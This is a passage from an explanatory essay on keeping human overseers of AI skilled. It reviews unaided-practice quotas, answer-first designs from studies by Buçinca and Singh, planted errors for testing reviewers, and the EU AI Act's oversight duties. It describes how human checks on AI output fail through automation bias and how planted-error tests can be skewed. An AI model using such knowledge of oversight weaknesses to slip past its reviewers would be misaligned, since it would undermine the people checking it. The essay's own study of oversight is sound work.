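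This is stricter than the recent-practice rule for airline pilots, but Gan and Gan report no evidence that seven shifts are enough to preserve an operator's ability to diagnose a fault. As Bainbridge worried, an operator may spend many shifts watching a plant that works perfectly. The annual test and the practised emergencies probably do more than the shifts to reveal or prevent a loss of skill.

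The evidence for practice in general is stronger than the evidence for any particular quota. People in one of the flight-simulator experiments caught more of the automation's failures after monitoring the gauges by hand for ten minutes. Gan and Gan also cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular clinical skills better than traditional training. A hospital can't determine from either result how often an experienced doctor needs to work without AI.

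The main drawback of practising without AI is that people work more slowly or less accurately while they do it. If a clinic switches off its detection software one day a week, doctors may miss growths that the software would have marked. Practising on old recordings puts no patient at risk, but someone has to prepare cases with known answers, and these may differ from the cases the software gets wrong. If the software fails because a case is unlike those it was trained on, its users will probably find the case unfamiliar too.

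Reviewers also have to practise the skill they will need. A programmer who writes small programs by hand every Friday may still be unable to find a fault in a large one written by an agent. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations apply the whole nuclear arrangement to reviewers of automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch rather than on hours.

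### An answer before the AI's

Reviewers can also get some practice on every case if they have to answer before they see what the AI recommends. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

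Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, the first group picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time and followed the AI's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. For people who used the other designs, the figures were 27 and 48 per cent.

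This is a real improvement, but people with no AI picked the right ingredient on the same questions 49 per cent of the time. The three designs also did not significantly improve results across all the questions, presumably because people who thought first also rejected some good suggestions. The researchers combined the designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences among them, so it's unclear whether answering first works better than a short delay. Participants also found these designs more complex to use.

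Buçinca and colleagues measured how people performed with the AI but not what they could do later. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment on nutrition, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help people learn.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to a reviewer's work. In 2023, the researchers gave 97 graduate students on a data science course a correct program and a faulty one, and asked them to write a hint for fixing the faulty one. One group worked alone. Another could click to see a hint written by GPT-4. The third wrote a hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised their own. The researchers warned both AI groups that GPT-4's hints could be wrong or incomplete.

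About 45 per cent of the hints from students who worked alone identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25 per cent when students could see the AI's hint from the start and 12.5 per cent when they could see it only after a first attempt. The students who wrote first produced significantly better hints than those who worked alone, but their advantage over those who had the AI's hint from the start was not significant.

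They also spent much longer on the task in the first week, a median of 28 minutes compared with 11 or 12 for the other groups. By the second week, the difference had mostly disappeared. They may have become quicker, or may have put less effort into a first version they knew they would revise.

At the end of the course, 55 students with similar prior knowledge took a test that emphasised debugging. Those who had written hints before getting AI help averaged 5.67 out of 10, those who had worked alone 5.70, and those with AI help from the start 4.75. These differences could easily be due to chance. Each student had written only two hints, so the test could show little about the effect of months of such practice.

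Students in both groups with AI generally missed the mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. Some of these were subtle, but in one the program simply rounded its answer to five decimal places when the instructions forbade it. One student who wrote first found a mistake and suggested a fix, then removed this from the final version, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it.

To keep reviewers from abandoning correct findings after they see the AI's answer, an organisation could record their first answers and ask them to explain any changes. The first answers would also show how well reviewers do alone, without a separate test. But the AI saves little time if reviewers must examine every case fully before seeing its answer. It may be enough to require this for a random sample of cases and for those where a mistake would be most serious.

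### Planted errors

Airport security uses planted errors to keep screeners looking for things they almost never see. Software inserts images of guns, knives or explosives into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. After the screener responds or fails to, a message reveals that the item was not real. The screener gets practice and immediate feedback, and the airport learns how many of the images each screener catches.

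An organisation could plant mistakes in AI answers it had already verified and remove them before anyone acted on the answers, so it would not need a less accurate assistant. The planted mistakes would also give reviewers something to find as the AI improves, when they would otherwise have to be paid more and more to stay vigilant.

Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback gives some indirect evidence that this could work with chatbots. When people found out immediately that they had accepted a wrong answer, they rejected more wrong answers later without becoming suspicious of everything. They followed 92 per cent of the chatbot's right answers, compared with 88 per cent for people without feedback or a bonus. But Shaw and Nave did not test the feedback separately from the bonus. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, and the experiment lasted only seven puzzles, so an employer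 can't infer from it what one planted error a week would do over several years.

People may respond to planted errors by objecting more often instead of looking more carefully. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers who work without a checker and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work catch 50 per cent of errors. If they raise false alarms on 20 per cent, they catch 79 per cent of errors with the same skill. A manager who counted only the planted errors they caught would think they had improved a great deal.

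The rarer real errors are, the more good answers reviewers hold up for each error they catch. If ten of 10,000 answers are wrong, these reviewers would catch about three more errors but hold up about 1,500 more good answers. That might be worthwhile when screening luggage for bombs, but not when checking spelling. An organisation might accept the false alarms for a while in an emergency, when the usual checker is not working. For everyday work, it should count both the false alarms and the errors that reviewers catch.

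Planted errors could also damage trust, as Bainbridge warned. Telling people afterwards which mistakes were deliberate should help, since they can then judge the AI by its own record. But a reviewer who notices something odd might still assume it is another test and fail to report a real fault, or might resent an employer who keeps trying to catch them out.

In some jobs, a planted error is dangerous in itself. A picture of a gun can't hurt anyone, but a nurse might act on a planted wrong dose before being told it was planted. A hospital would have to block the dose automatically or use fictional patients, but staff might recognise the fictional ones and check only those carefully.

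The choice of planted errors also matters, because people may learn to guard only against the kinds they have met, as in the Berlin spacecraft simulator. If a hospital plants only tenfold overdoses, its nurses may get good at spotting extra zeros but still miss a drug that the patient is allergic to. Gan and Gan also warn that planted errors measure only how well people catch the types of error someone thought to plant.

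Planted errors may be most useful as a test of how well reviewers catch mistakes. A good AI's real mistakes are too rare to measure this, and nobody may ever discover the ones a reviewer misses. The test has to be fairly large. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, an organisation could tell reviewers who catch half of all errors from those who catch 90 per cent, but it could not detect the skill they lose in a single period. If one case in 20 contained a planted error, a reviewer would have to see 2,000 cases to meet 100 planted errors.

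Running the automated checker on the same cases would show whether it had become worse. Comparing reviewers' results with and without the checker would show whether they were using its evidence well or just deferring to it.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

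Neither duty applies yet. Both articles belong to Chapter III of the Act, and most of its obligations for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Software that screens job applicants falls under the earlier date, and AI in medical devices under the later one.

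Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should verify that they could manage while an automated component is unavailable. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training did not prevent it.

The AI Act sets no limit on how long an overseer can go without unaided practice. An employer could appoint a competent overseer in 2027, train them, and never again ask them to judge a case without the AI. A reactor operator who went without practice would lose active status within a few months. The Act's flexibility has some advantages, because a single quota of unaided work would make little sense for both a bank that assesses loans and a hospital that reads scans, and nobody knows the right quota for either. But it leaves employers to decide how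 much practice their overseers need and how to test them.
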